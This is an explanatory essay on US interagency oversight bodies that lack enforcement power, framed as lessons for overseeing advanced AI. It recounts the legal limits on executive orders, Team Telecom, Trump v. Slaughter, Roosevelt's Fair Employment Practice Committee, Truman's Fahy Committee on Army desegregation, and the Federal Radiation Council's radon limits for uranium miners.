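# Interagency oversight bodies without enforcement power: historical cases and options for advanced AI

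## What these bodies are and where their authority comes from

An interagency body is a committee, council or task force whose members represent several government departments or agencies. Governments set one up when a problem concerns more than one department. For example, when a foreign company wants to buy an American cable operator, diplomats, the military, the police and trade officials all have a view. A US President can create such a body by signing a memorandum or an executive order, which is a written directive to the executive branch. Presidents have done so to address racial discrimination in war factories, radiation exposure, genetically engineered organisms and, in 2026, the most capable AI models. Most of these groups cannot fine anyone, withhold a licence, file a lawsuit or give an order that binds a private company.

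Suppose a committee of officials from six departments spends four months studying the security of chemical plants and concludes that the plants need stricter rules. Only one department has statutory authority to write them. Its secretary declines because she thinks the work would tie up inspectors she needs elsewhere, and she knows that the congressional subcommittee that sets her budget agrees. The committee has a mandate from the President, and five departments support its report, but it has no legal means of making her issue the rules.

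Bodies of this type share four features. The executive branch creates them on its own initiative. Their members come from departments whose interests compete. They hold a mandate, which may be to advise, to review, to coordinate or to settle disputes. And they have no enforcement power of their own, meaning no legal authority to compel an outcome by licence, fine, order or lawsuit. (A member agency may have plenty of it, and much depends on whether that agency will use it for the group.)

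Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that coordination required by statute can blur who in the executive branch is accountable for a decision, and can insulate ordinary agencies from the President much as if they were independent commissions. A body created by executive order has a different weakness. The President can reshape or abolish it with another order, and departments will take it about as seriously as they think he does.

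### What an executive order can do

Congress usually gives legal powers to specific officials, so the Secretary of one department may issue certain regulations while the head of another may grant certain permits. It also divides these powers finely. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) opens with President Obama's 2011 joke that the Interior Department is in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. An executive order can direct how these officials use the powers they already hold and can put them on a committee together, but it cannot give the committee a power over private parties that no statute contains.

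The Supreme Court drew this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, with a national steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The justices ruled by six votes to three that a President's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. In a concurrence that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson added that presidential power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, weakest when the action goes against the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress has neither approved nor forbidden it. Sawyer, unlike the secretary in the chemical-plant example, did as the President asked, but even with his cooperation the order could not bind private companies without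 law behind it.

Lawyers also dispute how far a President may direct his own officials, and *Pooling Powers* (Renan, 2015) cites both sides. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, defended presidential directives to agencies, while Peter Strauss argued that a President may supervise the officials Congress named but may not make their decisions for them. On Strauss's view, the President could press or replace the reluctant secretary but could not sign her rule himself.

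Modern executive orders usually end with a clause saying that they create no right or benefit enforceable in court against the United States. If a department ignores such an order, a company or campaign group therefore cannot sue under the order, though it may still have a claim under the department's own statute. In practice, only the President can enforce the order, acting through his appointees, and he has limited attention to give it.

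Congress also controls these bodies through funding. Its spending bills have long included a "pass the hat" prohibition, which stops agencies from jointly financing an interagency group unless a statute specifically approves support from more than one agency. As Renan described the rule in 2015, a single participating agency has to pay all of the group's costs. Presidents plan for this. A 2009 order, for example, created a structure of dozens of agencies and made the Justice Department pay for it. This arrangement allows the group to operate, but it makes the staff dependent on one member, which may well have a stake in the outcome. A separate restriction, the Russell Amendment of 1944, cuts off money after a year for operational bodies that Congress has not approved.

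Congress can remove this difficulty when it wants a body to function. The text of the fiscal 2026 funding agreement from the Senate Appropriations Committee provides $21 million for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. A Senate bill in the same session would let the foreign investment committee's chair transfer the money to any member department, once the appropriations committees of both chambers agree.

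### Why agencies hold out

A department that refuses a committee's request may be stubborn, or it may be obeying the law. Each agency's statutes define its mission and limit its spending. The Economy Act of 1932, for instance, lets agencies buy services from one another, but an agency cannot use such a purchase to fund work that its own statute does not allow. If an official changes a programme to suit a committee, an auditor or a judge may later find the change unlawful.

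Political incentives have the same effect. An agency's budget comes from particular congressional subcommittees, and other committees can call its head to testify. None of these committees has to care about another department's goals. Renan also reports the scholar Jonathan Macey's argument that when Congress builds an agency around a single industry, it gives that industry lasting access, and the agency draws its experts from the firms it regulates. An interagency committee asks such an agency to listen to people whose support it has never needed.

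Secrecy also gives intelligence officers and regulators good reasons to avoid working closely together. Officers who share what they know with a regulator risk exposing how they learned it. The regulator may have trouble defending a rule in court if it cannot show the evidence behind it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether either side is using secrecy as an excuse.

Freeman and Rossi also cite policy disagreements and clashes of personality and culture. They conclude that when agencies simply refuse to coordinate, someone has to provide either a process for resolving disputes or strong oversight by a central decision-maker. A group with no enforcement power has to get one of these from outside.

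### Two accounts of what coordination gains and risks

Congress repeatedly gives overlapping or fragmented powers to several agencies, creating what Freeman and Rossi call "shared regulatory space". Merging the agencies won't solve the problem, so Freeman and Rossi ask which tools make the sharing work. They examine requirements that one agency consult another, written agreements between agencies, joint rules, and management from the White House. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work, drew on their study when it proposed similar reforms.

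Their favourite example is a joint rule on vehicles by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). After decades of working largely apart, the two agencies formed joint technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's methods of estimating costs and benefits. NHTSA revised parts of its model based on EPA research, but both agencies kept their own models. Carmakers got a harmonised set of national standards and could no longer expect to play one regulator off against the other.

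Freeman and Rossi generally expect coordination to bring better information, less duplication, lower costs for firms and regulators over time, and agencies that monitor one another. They also acknowledge that it takes staff time and that a veto can lead to long negotiations. Agencies that share responsibility may neglect their duties and blame each other for the failure. Vetoes carry a worse danger, because an interest group that captures one veto-holding agency could disable the whole effort. The years after the 2008 financial crisis offer some support for this worry. Citing press reporting, Freeman and Rossi write that large banks appealed repeatedly to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and that these appeals seem to have undermined efforts by another regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, to modify mortgages and wind up failing banks.

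On balance they think coordination is worth the trouble, and the case for it looks strong for agencies in the position of EPA and NHTSA. But both agencies had their own statutory power to regulate vehicles. The vehicle rule is much weaker evidence that coordination would work for a committee that has no such power and faces a department that does not want to act.

Renan comes closer to that predicament, because she starts from the executive branch. She uses "pooling" for an arrangement that the executive sets up without instructions from Congress, in which two or more separate agencies combine their legal authority, expertise or other resources. Together they can do things that none of them could do alone. One of her examples is a cybersecurity agreement between the National Security Agency, which had the skills but faced legal and political obstacles to leading at home, and the Department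 of Homeland Security, which didn't face those obstacles but lacked the skills.

Another is Team Telecom, a group of officials from the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the FBI. The group had no statutory power of its own to regulate telephone or cable companies. But anyone who wants to land an undersea cable in the United States needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must also approve certain licences where foreign ownership exceeds 25 percent. While an application was pending at the FCC, Team Telecom negotiated a security agreement with the company, and the FCC then made the licence conditional on compliance with it.

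The terms could be demanding. Some agreements required a company to keep customer data and equipment on American soil, to describe its network in detail, to seek approval before buying certain equipment, or to let the government approve a member of its board. By 2013, according to press reports that Renan cites, three of the four largest wireless carriers operated under such agreements. (President Trump gave the group a formal structure by executive order in 2020.)

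This is the clearest example of borrowed power, a legal power that belongs to one member agency, or to the President, and that officials use to carry out what a group wants. The companies negotiated because they could not do business without the licence, and the FCC cooperated because it had decided in 1997 to defer to the executive branch on national security and law enforcement in these cases. If either the licence or the FCC's consent had been missing, Team Telecom could only have tried persuasion.

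Renan is more uneasy than Freeman and Rossi about pooling that succeeds. Team Telecom in effect regulated an industry under a power that Congress never granted it. Pooling can let an agency work around limits that Congress placed on it alone, and it can hide who made a decision. She cites the House intelligence committee's complaint that officials were labelling intelligence work as military activity and so not reporting it to the committee. Courts offer little help, since they rarely ask the executive to explain why it chose to pool. For Renan, a group that overcomes a department's resistance may also have overcome a safeguard. That seems right, so getting a reluctant agency to act does not by itself prove that oversight is good.

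### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the past century, independent commissions such as the FCC posed a special problem for interagency groups. Freeman and Rossi wrote in 2012 that Presidents were usually less able to direct these commissions because of limits on appointing and removing their members. If a commission refused to go along, the group had no higher authority to take the dispute to.

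President Trump challenged this arrangement in Executive Order 14215 of February 2025. He required independent regulatory agencies to submit their significant regulations to White House review, which earlier Presidents had required only of ordinary executive agencies. He also told officials throughout the executive branch not to advance legal interpretations that contradict his own or the Attorney General's. He exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

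The following month he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without alleging any of the misconduct that the statute required for removal. She sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from removal at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court, and that officers with such power "exercise the President's power, not their own".

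The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes as on precarious legal footing. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia, called the opinion's language extraordinarily broad in a Philadelphia Inquirer report (2026). The justices left open what happens to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and did not address whether a President may directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head.

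The Federal Reserve is the main exception. The Congressional Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, as upholding protection for the Reserve's governors because of the Reserve's distinct history. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) is more cautious, reporting that the governor in question, Lisa Cook, keeps her post while the case continues in the lower courts.

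An interagency group can now take a dispute with most commissions to the President, who has the power to fire the commissioner who refused. This helps the group only if the President takes its side. If he prefers inaction, the ruling weakens any commissioner who wants to act. The ruling also does not expand a commission's power over private companies. Roberts cited *Youngstown* as a reminder that the President "is not all powerful", so expanding that power would still require a statute.

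### How a group without power can still get action

Presidential backing helps most directly, and Freeman and Rossi note that even an adviser who only seems close to the President gains influence over agencies. Members can also escalate a dispute to more senior officials and finally to the President. If the dispute is about law, they can send it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinion settles it. A group can borrow a power from a member agency, as Team Telecom did with the FCC's licences. If a group controls information because it runs the tests or receives the reports, even a reluctant department may find it hard to work without the group.

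Deadlines help, especially when the President also specifies what happens if the group or the objecting agency does nothing, and that outcome leaves an agency worse off for stalling. When a refusal becomes public, the department's head may have to defend it to reporters and to Congress. Budget pressure works more slowly. White House budget officials can favour or squeeze a department's programmes in the next budget request, and Congress decides what the department actually gets.

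## Two presidential committees against discrimination, 1941 to 1950

In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt signed an executive order against racial discrimination and created a committee to help carry it out. President Truman did the same in 1948. The members of both committees were private citizens, including lawyers, union officials, publishers and businessmen, rather than department representatives. But both committees lacked enforcement power, as most interagency bodies do, and both had to deal with organisations that openly refused to change. These were mainly private employers and unions for Roosevelt's committee and the United States Army for Truman's.

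### The Fair Employment Practice Committee

In 1941, many American factories hiring for war production turned away Black applicants. A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of sleeping-car porters, organised a march on Washington to demand defence jobs. *The March on Washington Movement, the Fair Employment Practices Committee*, a scholarly history of the campaign, credits this pressure with convincing Roosevelt to act. On 25 June he issued *Executive Order 8802* (1941), which banned discrimination in defence industries and the federal government. Randolph called off the march in exchange, according to *Executive Order 8802 to Prohibit Discrimination in the Defense Industry* on the teaching site DocsTeach.

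A worker who thought an employer had rejected him because of his race could complain to the new Fair Employment Practice Committee (FEPC). Its staff investigated and, if the complaint held up, tried to settle it with the employer. Roosevelt had told the committee to take "appropriate steps to redress grievances which it finds to be valid", but did not specify them. In practice the committee could question company officials at a public hearing, publish its findings and issue a directive telling the employer to stop discriminating. It could also recommend measures to departments and the President. If an employer ignored a directive, the committee's last resort was to refer the case to the President.

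Roosevelt also required departments to put a non-discrimination clause in their defence contracts. In principle, a department could cancel the contract of a company that broke the clause, and the committee might have relied on this power. But the decision belonged to the department, and a department waiting for ships or shells had a strong reason to keep the contract going.

The committee's position in the government soon became a problem too. In 1942 Roosevelt placed it under the War Manpower Commission, which allocated workers among war industries. The committee was preparing hearings on railroads whose agreements with white unions kept Black workers out of better jobs, but in January 1943 the commission's head, Paul McNutt, called the hearings off. McNutt's job was to keep war industries staffed, so he had reasons to avoid a fight with the railroads, and as the committee's superior he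 could stop it from even asking questions in public. Critics called the committee impotent after the move, and several of its more prominent members resigned, according to JTA's *New Committee to Combat Racial Discrimination in Employment Formed by Roosevelt*, a 1943 news report.

With Randolph's movement still applying pressure, Roosevelt re-established the committee in May 1943 through *Executive Order 9346* (1943). He opened the order by arguing that winning the war demanded "the maximum employment of all available workers". The new committee answered directly to him, and its new chairman, Monsignor Francis Haas, had helped settle more than 1,500 labour disputes. It also gained regional offices and a wider jurisdiction, according to the historian's introduction in Teaching American History's *Executive Order No. 9346*.

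Once it was no longer under McNutt, the committee held its railroad hearings and directed the railroads and unions to stop discriminating. Southern railroads refused. The committee then referred the case to Roosevelt, who appointed another panel to negotiate with them, which also failed to get them to comply. The committee had regained its place in the hierarchy and used every step in its process, but it still had no statutory power to compel the railroads to promote a Black fireman. Roosevelt could have pressed them harder, but he depended on them to move troops and freight.

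The Philadelphia transit strike of August 1944 ended differently. The committee had pressed the city's transit company to let Black employees train as streetcar drivers, and the company eventually began to do so. White workers walked out in protest, stranding war workers in a major centre of arms production. Within days Roosevelt ordered the Army to take over the lines under the War Labor Disputes Act, a 1943 statute that let the President seize facilities when a strike threatened war production. The Army warned strikers that they could lose their jobs and draft deferments. The strikers went back to work, and the Black employees resumed their training.

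The result in Philadelphia matched what the committee had asked for, but it depended on a mistake by the committee's opponents, which no committee can plan on. Congress had written the statute to deal with strikes, so the white workers who walked out in opposition to the committee gave Roosevelt the legal ground for sending in troops. If the company had quietly kept refusing and nobody had walked out, he could not have used the law in the same way.

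### How much did the FEPC change?

According to the National Archives, most historians have regarded the FEPC as powerless and ineffectual, especially in the South. The railroad case supports that view. But a committee that loses its most public fights may still settle many smaller complaints, and employers may change their hiring to avoid a hearing. Measuring these effects requires separating the committee's influence from the war's.

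The economist William Collins (2001), in *Race, Roosevelt, and Wartime Production*, examined fair employment in the labour markets of the Second World War. Black economic progress in the 1940s was remarkable compared with the decades before and after. Collins cites income estimates by James P. Smith suggesting that the decade was a turning point, but cautions that the census did not collect comprehensive income figures before 1940.

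Black men who got into defence industries earned more than those outside them, and they generally kept their jobs in the first years after the war. The jobs were therefore valuable, but this doesn't show that the committee opened them, because factories short of workers had a strong reason to hire Black applicants anyway. Black workers' wages also rose more in areas that received more war contracts, as one would expect if labour demand caused much of the gain. A convincing estimate of the committee's own effect would have to compare places or firms that had similar shortages but received different amounts of its attention. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the committee went where people complained, which was where employers resisted most or Black workers were best organised.

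As a source of influence, Roosevelt's manpower argument had the same weakness. It was persuasive while employers needed workers, but it would lose its force when the war ended.

### How Congress ended it

Southern Democrats in Congress fiercely resisted the committee's cases against segregation. Because Roosevelt had created the committee by executive order, they could get rid of it by cutting off its funding, without repealing a law. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia proposed the Russell Amendment, which Congress passed in 1944.

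The amendment survives as section 1347 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. The section sets the one-year limit on bodies that Congress has not approved and blocks two ways around it. A President cannot restart the year by replacing a body created by executive order with another that has substantially the same duties, because the law treats the new body as having existed since the first was created. Other agencies also generally cannot use their own funds to carry on the work.

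So a President could still create a committee on his own, but he needed Congress to keep it running. For the fiscal year that began in July 1945, Congress cut the FEPC's funds and attached conditions to them. Truman's order later that year, *Continuing the Work of the Fair Employment Practice Committee*, extended the committee only for the period and on the conditions that Congress had set. JTA's *Truman Bans Racial Discrimination in Federal Agencies; Orders Continuation of FEPC* gave the end date as 30 June 1946. Truman described the committee's work as investigating, making findings and recommendations, and reporting to him. Supporters came close to making the committee permanent by statute, but a strong voting bloc in Congress stopped them.

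### The Fahy Committee and the Army's two rules

Truman addressed segregation in the armed forces in 1948, an election year. On 14 July, delegates to the Democratic convention overruled his administration and adopted a platform that called for desegregating the military. His staff was drafting an order on the subject, and he decided to add a committee to implement it, according to the chronology in the Truman Library's *Desegregation of Armed Forces*. Randolph had been calling for a draft boycott, but he cancelled it after Truman signed Executive Order 9981 on 26 July.

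Truman declared a policy of "equality of treatment and opportunity" in the armed services, to take effect as rapidly as possible without impairing efficiency or morale. He did not mention segregation. He authorised a seven-member committee to examine the services' practices, confer with their civilian secretaries and make recommendations. The committee could not change regulations, but Truman ordered departments to supply whatever information it needed and told members of the armed services to testify and produce documents on request. It became known as the Fahy Committee after its chairman, Charles Fahy, a former Solicitor General.

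Two Army rules mattered most. The first was a quota that held Black soldiers to 10 percent of the Army's strength. The second restricted them to all-Black units and to "overhead" jobs, meaning housekeeping work on Army posts. This second rule could keep a fully qualified Black soldier from filling a vacancy in a white unit.

The Defense Department was polite to the committee but tried to work around it, as the Army historian Morris MacGregor describes in *The Fahy Committee Versus the Department of Defense*, a chapter of his *Integration of the Armed Forces*. James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, offered documents and witnesses but insisted that policy was his to make. An aide told the services that their representatives on the department's personnel board were not expected "to assist Fahy". Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, issued a directive on equal treatment in April 1949,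 and one of Fahy's assistants later charged that Johnson meant it to put the committee out of business. The chairman of Johnson's personnel board admitted that the directive's wording was so broad that it "permits almost any practice under it".

Some committee members wanted Fahy to dictate to the services. He thought the public would side with the generals, who had just won a world war, and that the services could evade an order they did not believe in. He preferred to negotiate until the Army had adopted changes and begun carrying them out. Truman told the committee to take all the time it needed.

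### Answering the efficiency argument

Army leaders defended segregation mainly on grounds of morale and fighting strength, and rarely as a good in itself. General Omar Bradley, the Army's Chief of Staff, testified that a unit has high morale when its men have confidence in one another, and that forcing integration on the Army before the country accepted it could damage that confidence. The Secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, warned against integrating at any pace that might weaken the Army in battle. These claims were hard to refute, and they made moral objections seem irrelevant.

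Edwin Kenworthy, the committee's executive secretary, had no doubt that segregation was immoral, but he expected moral appeals to the Army to fail. He suggested arguing from the Army's own concerns instead, and asked Fahy whether segregation might itself be damaging morale and efficiency. To answer that, the committee had to know how the Army assigned its men.

Roy Davenport, a Black civilian who worked in the Army's personnel administration, became the committee's guide. He was wary of another outside group hoping to reform the Army, and Kenworthy had to persuade him that the committee was serious. In April 1949 Kenworthy invited him and Fahy to his home. Fahy was inclined to accept the Army's reply to Johnson's directive as a slow but certain route to integration. Davenport told him the reply was worthless because its language was so vague that training centres could keep excluding qualified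 Black soldiers while appearing to comply. Fahy took the document to a corner of the room and read it again, and witnesses remembered him flushing with anger.

Davenport and Major James Fowler, a Black personnel officer, then took the committee through the Army's records. The committee published the results in its final report, *Freedom to Serve* (listed in the Truman Library's collection as *A Report by The President's Committee*, 1950). In August 1949 the Army had 490 active occupational specialties. It had no positions for Black soldiers in 198 of them, many of which were seriously short of men. Of the 106 technical courses open to recruits after basic training, only 21 had places for Black soldiers. The Army reserved 1,741 places in the courses for white soldiers and 82 for Black soldiers.

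Army officials denied that this was discrimination, saying it would be wasteful to train men for jobs that did not exist in their units. If a Black recruit had the aptitude to repair radios but no Black unit had a position for a radio repairman, the Army would not classify him as one or send him to radio school. He could not fill a vacancy in a white unit, even if it had been open for months. Each decision made sense given the one before it, and all of them followed from the rule that he must serve in a Black unit.

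The committee also answered the Army's complaints about the combat record of Black units. The Army had found that a white unit became dangerously weak when more than 5 to 10 percent of its men were in the lowest of five grades on its classification test. Yet it had sent Black units into battle with 49 percent of their men in that grade. Concentrating men with little schooling in separate units had helped produce the failures that the Army then cited as a reason for segregation.

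Integration in the other services came close to testing its effect on morale. The Navy had already integrated its general service, but Army defenders replied that this worked only because Black sailors were about 2 percent of the men concerned. The Air Force, where 7.2 percent of enlisted men were Black, began integrating in June 1949. By the end of January 1950, about 74 percent of its Black personnel served in integrated units. Commanders told the committee's staff that the problems they had initially feared had not occurred. This is good evidence against the prediction of widespread trouble, but it is weaker evidence on the Army's central worry, because serving on an air base differs from fighting in an infantry platoon.

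The quota was hard to defend as efficient. From April to November 1949 the Army accepted no new Black recruits because the quota was full, yet it kept re-enlisting soldiers of both races who scored far below its current standard for new recruits. It would therefore refuse a Black applicant in the top grade and re-enlist a Black private near the bottom.

The committee agreed with the Army that it received more than its share of men with low scores, partly because the Navy and Air Force set higher entry standards. In May 1949 the committee asked the Army to open all jobs, open all schools, assign soldiers by ability and need, and abolish the racial quota. It never demanded immediate, total integration, but it expected segregation to disappear gradually if the Army accepted all four requests. It proposed limits based on test scores in place of the quota.

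### From argument to agreement

The evidence gave the committee a strong case, but the Army kept offering versions of its existing policy. On 30 September 1949 Johnson approved an Army plan and announced it to the press without consulting the committee. In the plan, Gordon Gray, who had succeeded Royall, agreed to open all jobs and schools, but he kept the enlistment quota and did not provide for Black specialists to join white units. MacGregor thinks Johnson wanted to present the committee with a finished decision and leave Truman little excuse to prolong the talks.

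Fahy asked the White House to hold off commenting on Johnson's announcement. David Niles, Truman's adviser on racial matters, advised the President to call it a progress report, and Truman did so, adding that his aim was the racial integration of the Army. Soon afterwards Niles told the Army that it must submit any revision of its racial policy to the White House before publication, and that the President's approval would depend on the committee's views. This was the turning point in the committee's influence, because although it still had no legal power over the Army, in practice the Army now needed its consent to publish a new policy.

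The old, more restrictive policy stayed in force until a new one replaced it. Officers who disliked reform could therefore wait for the committee to submit its recommendations and disband, and Kenworthy believed that some of them planned to do so. The committee used publicity to make delay uncomfortable.

At the end of October Army staff officers gave the committee an opening. Some commanders had read Gray's plan as permission to put Black specialists in white units, so the staff sent a message forbidding this without orders from headquarters. Kenworthy routinely left his Pentagon office and desk unlocked, hoping that Black employees in the message centres would tell him about any trickery. A few days later he found a copy of the message in his drawer and took it to a friend at the Washington Post. Gray learned from the newspapers what his own staff had done, and he angrily had the message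 rescinded.

This was the only time Kenworthy broke his rule of negotiating in private. Usually the threat of going public was enough. On 9 December, for example, he telephoned the White House and read out a press statement that Fahy had drafted. Philleo Nash, Niles's assistant, asked the committee not to release it but to write down what it wanted from the Army, and assured Kenworthy that the White House would order the Army to comply.

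The two sides reached agreement without an order. Davenport told Gray privately that the staff officers advising Gray had deceived him. On 27 December Fahy met Gray and General J. Lawton Collins, the new Chief of Staff, and described what the Army and the country lost when one qualified soldier was refused a job because of his colour. Gray objected that the committee's proposal would end segregation completely, but he agreed to try it, and Fahy accepted less mandatory wording in return. Kenworthy later called Gray's talk with Davenport decisive. But Kenworthy was hardly a neutral witness, and the White House was pressing Gray at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much persuasion alone achieved.

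On 16 January 1950 the Army announced that it would assign qualified Black soldiers to any unit without regard to race. The Army and the committee still disagreed about the quota, and argued over what share of recruits would be Black without it. Army staff predicted 15 to 20 percent of monthly enlistments if the minimum test score was 90, and 19 to 31 percent if it was 80. The committee replied that the staff had forgotten to subtract young men who were still at school or could not qualify. It estimated 5 percent with a minimum score of 90 and 10.6 percent with a minimum of 80.

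On 1 March Gray went directly to Truman and offered to drop the quota, provided that he could control enlistment by race again if "a disproportionate balance of racial strengths" resulted. Truman agreed, and the Army opened recruiting from April. The committee had got the quota removed, but the Army already had the President's permission to bring back racial controls, and neither man had defined "disproportionate".

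### What waited for Korea

The committee's members doubted that the Army would keep its word without supervision. They wanted to recommend a watchdog group in their final report, but Niles persuaded them to leave it out because it would imply that the services could not be trusted. Truman dissolved the committee on 6 July 1950, less than two weeks after the Korean War began.

The members had good reason to worry. The Army's first list covered forty specialties in which commanders were to assign Black soldiers without regard to race, and by July the Army had added only seven more. It had also disbanded the staff group responsible for monitoring the new policy. Kenworthy concluded that the Army intended to do as little as possible. Davenport later thought him too gloomy, since the Army was also integrating basic training and sending more Black recruits into combat jobs. But in April 1951, almost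 three years after Truman's order, 98 percent of the Army's Black soldiers still served in segregated units, as MacGregor reports in a later chapter, *The Army Integrates*.

The Korean War changed this quickly. The Army doubled in size in five months, and Black units filled up, some to 60 percent over their authorised strength. White units in Korea needed replacements for men lost in battle. In August 1950 the commander of the 9th Infantry Regiment put Black replacements into two depleted white battalions, and other commanders did the same. At home, training commanders could not predict how many recruits of each race would arrive on a given day. The commander of Fort Jackson in South Carolina called sorting them by race "ridiculous" and assigned most without regard to colour. All nine training divisions had integrated by March 1951.

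Army leaders followed their field commanders somewhat reluctantly. A board of senior officers endorsed segregation in early 1950, and did so again in April 1951 even though it acknowledged that integrated units in Korea had succeeded. The next month General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded American forces in the Far East, formally asked to integrate his command. The Army approved his request on 1 July and ordered plans for worldwide integration that December. By October 1953, 95 percent of Black soldiers served in integrated units, and the last major all-Black unit disbanded in November 1954.

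Commanders short of men would probably have mixed their units whatever the committee had said, and many did so without orders, which could suggest that the committee hardly mattered. MacGregor gives it more credit, arguing that the Army integrated mainly because its leaders finally accepted the committee's definition of efficiency, which troops then demonstrated in combat.

Ending the quota may have been the committee's more practical contribution. Black soldiers rose from 10.2 percent of enlisted strength in April 1950 to 13.2 percent in December 1952. During the first nine months of the war they averaged 18 percent of first-time enlistments, much closer to the Army's forecast than to the committee's, although neither had forecast for a war. The committee's error helped its cause, because these men overfilled the Black units and made segregation hard to run. Under the quota, the Army could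 have turned away many of the volunteers, though not the draftees.

The committee refuted the Army's best argument for segregation and removed a rule that would have eased the pressure on segregated units, but this does not make it the main cause of integration. The war then made integration urgent, which neither the committee nor the White House had managed to do.

### The President's command and its limits

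Truman was Commander in Chief, and the Secretary of the Army worked for him. He could help the Fahy Committee just by withholding approval from an Army document. Roosevelt had similar authority over the federal agencies within the FEPC's reach, but most of the important employers were private. He could have helped the FEPC against the railroads only if he had a law that applied to the case and risked a fight with companies that carried the war's freight.

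Truman commanded the Army, but it did not comply automatically. The quota ended twenty months after his order, and most of the change in practice came later still. Truman had announced a principle, and Army staff officers knew far better than he did how to satisfy the wording without changing assignments. The committee found out which rules kept segregation going and told him exactly what to ask for. The FEPC also investigated carefully, but the President could not order the railroads to stop discriminating, even if he knew exactly what they were doing.

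Congress was also less of a threat to the Fahy Committee than to the FEPC. Truman had provided that the Fahy Committee would last until he ended it, so Army officers could not count on it ending soon, whereas the FEPC's opponents could wait for the next appropriation. Early in 1952 a Defense Department official told Senator Russell, by then chairman of the Armed Services Committee, that the Army was going to integrate to improve military efficiency. Russell replied that he would neither help nor hinder, and that nobody else would hinder it either. He had been much more opposed to federal intervention in private employment.

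When Truman received the Fahy Committee's report in May 1950, he urged the Senate to vote on a bill for a permanent fair employment commission. In a statement published by the Truman Library, he said the committee's work showed "what can be accomplished by a commission in this admittedly difficult field". Opponents filibustered the bill, and it did not pass.

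## The Federal Radiation Council and the uranium miners, 1959 to 1970

In 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower formed the Federal Radiation Council from the heads of federal departments, whereas the Fahy Committee's members had been private citizens with no department to defend. The council would later have to judge the dangers of uranium, which some of its members' departments needed.

Many Americans were then alarmed about radioactive fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on fallout in 1957 and 1959, and it emerged that the government had been taking its radiation standards from a private body of experts. On 3 April 1959 the White House announced a study of how federal agencies organised their radiation and health work, according to The American Presidency Project. Eisenhower (1959) acted on the results that August. In *Executive Order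 10831*, he appointed the secretaries of Defense, Commerce, and Health, Education, and Welfare to the Federal Radiation Council, along with the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). He asked them to advise him on radiation and health and to improve coordination between agencies.

Congress confirmed the council by statute on 23 September, the date given in the White House's *Report of the Federal Radiation Council* (1960). The one-year funding limit on bodies that Congress had not approved therefore did not apply to the council.

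The AEC had the strongest conflict of interest. ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter by a presidential committee on radiation experiments, describes how the AEC set off a rush to the Colorado Plateau in 1948 by promising to buy, at a guaranteed price, all the uranium ore that anyone mined. *A Sociological Analysis of the Reduction of Hazardous Radiation in Uranium Mines* (Pearson, 1975) adds that the AEC itself owned more than a dozen mines. Yet the AEC held that its safety powers began only once the ore had left the ground. David Lilienthal, its first chairman, thought it unfortunate that an agency promoting atomic power also had to judge whether power plants were safe.

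The Defense Department wanted uranium for weapons. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare included the Public Health Service, which studied the miners but could not regulate the mines. The Labor and Agriculture Departments had also joined the Council by 1967. The Interior Department's Bureau of Mines employed the experts on mine inspection, but Interior had no vote on the Council.

The Federal Radiation Council drafted guidance, meaning recommended limits and practices for federal agencies. It had to persuade the President to issue the guidance, and each agency then applied it under its own laws. In an early memorandum to the President, the council reported that each member had checked the proposed guidance against his own statutory duties. The guidance would affect a mining company only if an agency turned it into a rule and sent an inspector.

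### Measuring radon in a mine

Uranium in rock decays through a series of elements, including the gas radon. Radon seeps into the air of a mine and decays into solid radioactive atoms of polonium, lead and bismuth, which officials at the time called "radon daughters". These cling to dust, and miners breathe them in. In the lungs they give off alpha particles, which travel only a tiny distance but damage the cells they hit. The main remedy is to ventilate the mine with fresh air so that the decay products don't build up.

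The Federal Radiation Council's *Guidance for the Control of Radiation Hazards in Uranium Mining* (1967) defines one working level (WL) as any mixture of these decay products in a litre of air that will eventually release 1.3 × 10⁵ million electron volts of alpha energy. A miner's exposure also depends on how long he breathes the air. One working level month (WLM) is the exposure from breathing air at 1 WL for 170 hours, about a month of work.

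A man who worked full time for a year in air at 10 WL therefore received 10 × 12 = 120 WLM, and would pass 1,000 WLM in his ninth year. To limit him to 12 WLM a year, the mine had to keep the air he breathed at an average of 1 WL, and to limit him to 3.6 WLM a year, it had to keep the average at 0.3 WL. The council estimated that in the late 1950s about a quarter of uranium miners worked in air above 10 WL.

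### What the Public Health Service found

Doctors in central Europe had linked uranium mining to lung cancer before the American industry began. When the AEC sampled several American mines in 1947, it found radon at levels comparable to those in the European mines, according to Pearson. In 1949, Colorado officials asked the Public Health Service to investigate, and fieldwork began the next year.

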